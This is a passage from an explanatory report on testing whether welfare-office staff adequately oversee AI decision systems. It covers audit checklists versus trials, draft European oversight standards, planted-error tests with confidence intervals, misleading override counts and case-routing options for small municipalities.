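| Approval before use | Evidence before anyone suffers harm | Delay; evidence becomes outdated |

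A city could combine these designs by requiring evidence before launch, dividing the daily work into layers and having an outside auditor check them. A small office cannot afford all of that, so it needs to know which checks are worth paying for.

### Checklists or trials?

Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe two ways of testing oversight in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. With a checklist, an auditor might ask whether the overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical trial, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors and overrode the outputs that needed overriding. A trial can also compare different screens or working conditions.

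A checklist takes little effort, but the welfare office could tick every box while its handlers approved whatever the screen showed. Checking for a stop function will reveal a fault if the function is missing, but it provides very little evidence of how people use one that works. Trials provide much better evidence but need people who know how to design experiments. The results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear whether every software update or change of staff requires a new trial.

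Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with trials, for example by running a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. An office can guard against this by writing down before the trial what result would count as a failure.

A trial cannot settle what the right answer is, so if lawyers disagree about whether a claimant acted dishonestly, researchers cannot simply count either answer as a missed error. They can use clearer cases, but then they learn less about how handlers deal with difficult ones.

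### The draft standard and the Spanish guide

A European standard on human oversight would give auditors a firmer basis for their checks, but it is still a draft and has moved to a different document. It was planned as part of EN 18229-1, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from February, still refers to that number. However, the version of EN 18229-1 that the European standards bodies submitted for comment in May covers only logging, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

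Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute (DIN) published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. If a provider follows the draft, its system is not yet presumed to comply with the Act.

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. DIN lists clauses on reaction times, overload, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. The testing clause is important because Article 14 mentions only awareness. For remote biometric identification, where the Act already requires two competent people to verify each match separately, the draft also has clauses on the reviewers' competence and on mechanisms to keep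 them independent.

The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A welfare office that buys a finished product will therefore benefit from the standard mostly through the product's provider. ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant for all types of organisations.

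Spain's AI supervisory agency, in a non-binding guide from December 2025, recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs (AESIA, 2025). Deployers would use it before launch and in training to find out whether staff trust the system too much. In one example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to notice this and enter the right amount. The mode should work only in test environments, because planted errors in live use could lead to real mistakes.

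AESIA also wants systems to log both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every output, even when there are many. This recommendation is the weakest part of its advice, because the Polish counsellors also saw every person individually and changed hardly any profiles.

### Why override counts mislead

Once an office logs both proposals and final decisions, it can count how often its staff override the system. The count alone is weak evidence of how good the oversight is. In the following example, two offices each use the same system for 1,000 cases. In each office, the system gets 100 cases wrong and the handlers override 60 outputs.

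| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 50 | 20 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 10 | 40 |
| Errors left | 100 − 50 + 10 = 60 | 100 − 20 + 40 = 120 |

Both offices have an override rate of 6 per cent. Office A's handlers removed 40 per cent of the errors, while Office B would have made fewer mistakes by following the system every time. The calculation assumes only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. A target would make the figure even less useful, because handlers told to override at least 6 per cent could override the system in a few files at the end of the month to reach it.

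A supervisor can learn more by rereading the 60 overridden files in each office. In Office A, 50 of the overrides turn out to be right, compared with 20 in Office B. But this doesn't reveal the errors that handlers accepted in the other 940 files. Office A has 50 of these errors and Office B has 80, so a random sample of 100 of those files would contain about five errors in Office A and eight or nine in Office B. That difference could easily be due to chance.

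### Planting errors

An office can find missed errors with less work if it knows where they are. It could take 500 closed files in which the right decision is clear, make the system's output wrong in 50 of them, and have handlers work through all 500. If they catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60 per cent.

With a different set of 50 errors, the same handlers might have caught a few more or a few fewer. The simplest formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 60 per cent plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is 1.96 times the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 46 to 72 per cent. So the office cannot be sure that its handlers catch even half of such errors. If it planted 200 errors and they caught 120, the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent.

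These formulas treat each file as an independent trial. If one tired handler reviewed twenty of the planted errors, the real uncertainty is greater than the calculated interval shows. The test is also a bad way to rank staff, because a handler who catches two out of five errors has an interval of roughly 12 to 77 per cent.

The 450 unchanged files matter too, because a handler who rejected every output would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the handlers wrongly reject 9 of the 450, or 2 per cent. In 1,000 real cases with 100 errors, handlers with these rates would correct 60 errors and add 18 new ones, leaving 58. If the provider improved the system so that only 20 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the same handlers would correct 12 errors but add about 20, leaving about 28. The office would then make more mistakes with the handlers than the 20 it would make without them, even though they were checking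 as well as before.

At these rates, oversight reduces the number of errors only if more than about 3 per cent of the outputs are wrong. This is a reason to send any disagreement to a second person before anyone reverses the output. Oversight may still be worth keeping for more accurate systems, since correcting one wrongful refusal may be worth several needless approvals.

The result depends heavily on which errors the office plants. A detection rate of 60 per cent could mean that handlers caught all 20 obvious errors but only 10 of 30 subtle ones. The office should therefore report separate rates for different types of error, such as wrong input data, facts the model never received and misapplied rules. People who know benefit law are best placed to design the files. Handlers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the office should at least use its normal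 caseload and time limits.

To test whether anyone would notice a disparity between groups, the office can give the team leader a fictional monthly table in which single parents have twice the false-positive rate of other claimants, and see whether anyone responds. This test is needed because errors planted in single files cannot show whether anyone would notice such a disparity.

### Which cases should reach a reviewer?

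Even good reviewers miss errors if they have too many files. Say a handler receives 40 outputs a day, of which four are wrong. With twelve minutes per file, the handler catches 30 per cent of the errors, or about one a day. With half an hour per file, the handler catches 70 per cent of the errors in the files checked, but has time for only 16 files. If the office chooses those 16 at random, they contain 1.6 errors on average, and the handler again catches about one. If the office can instead pick files in which errors are twice as common, the handler catches about two.

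One way to choose which cases a person should decide is by how uncertain the system is. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from this set.

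But the 95 per cent is an average over many cases, so it does not guarantee a correct answer for an unusual file such as the foster carer's. That file might get a single wrong answer and never be checked by a person.

A benefits office could therefore combine several rules. A person should review every output that would harm a claimant before it takes effect, partly because an unreviewed decision with serious effects may be unlawful under Article 22 of the GDPR. Handlers should spend more time on the kinds of file that the system is known to get wrong, such as those of self-employed people. They should also check a random sample of all other files, so that the office can estimate how often the system makes mistakes where nobody expects them.

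Which outputs are harmful depends on the system. A high fraud score can hurt an honest claimant, but with a tool like VioGén, the most dangerous error is a low rating for a woman in serious danger. Police who reviewed only high ratings would miss those cases.

### What a small municipality can do

Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that uncertainty about compliance may be worst for small businesses that cannot afford an AI compliance department. A small town with two case handlers is in a similar position. It also has too few cases to compare error rates reliably, and hiring a data scientist would not change that. Suppose it has 300 honest claimants, of whom 60 are single parents, and the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of the single parents and 5 per cent of the others. The town would expect six false flags in the first group and twelve in the second, and a few more or fewer could hide the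 difference between the rates or make it look twice as large.

The town can still do a good deal:

- **Ask before buying.** The contract can require a forced-error mode, error rates for different groups, and results from a trial with case handlers instead of the provider's own engineers.
- **Pool figures with other towns.** Ten towns that use the same product and plant five errors each have 50 results between them. These show how well handlers do on average, though not how well each town's handlers do. The towns can also share a statistician for a few days a year and combine their counts of false flags, if data-protection law allows it.
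- **Reread closed files.** If a colleague reads ten files a month with the score hidden, the town will have 120 comparisons after a year.
- **Name the person who can stop the system.** That person needs a deputy, a fixed date for looking at the figures, and a way to process claims without scores.

In a small team, two handlers who share an office will probably mention a strange score to each other. But they may also overlook the same problems, so it helps if someone from a neighbouring town does some of the rereading.

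If the provider will not supply test results and no other town uses the product, the municipality has no good evidence that its staff can oversee the score. Under Green's proposal, it could not use the system. With only a few hundred claims a year, it may not lose much, since two experienced handlers could check each file for missing documents without a score.
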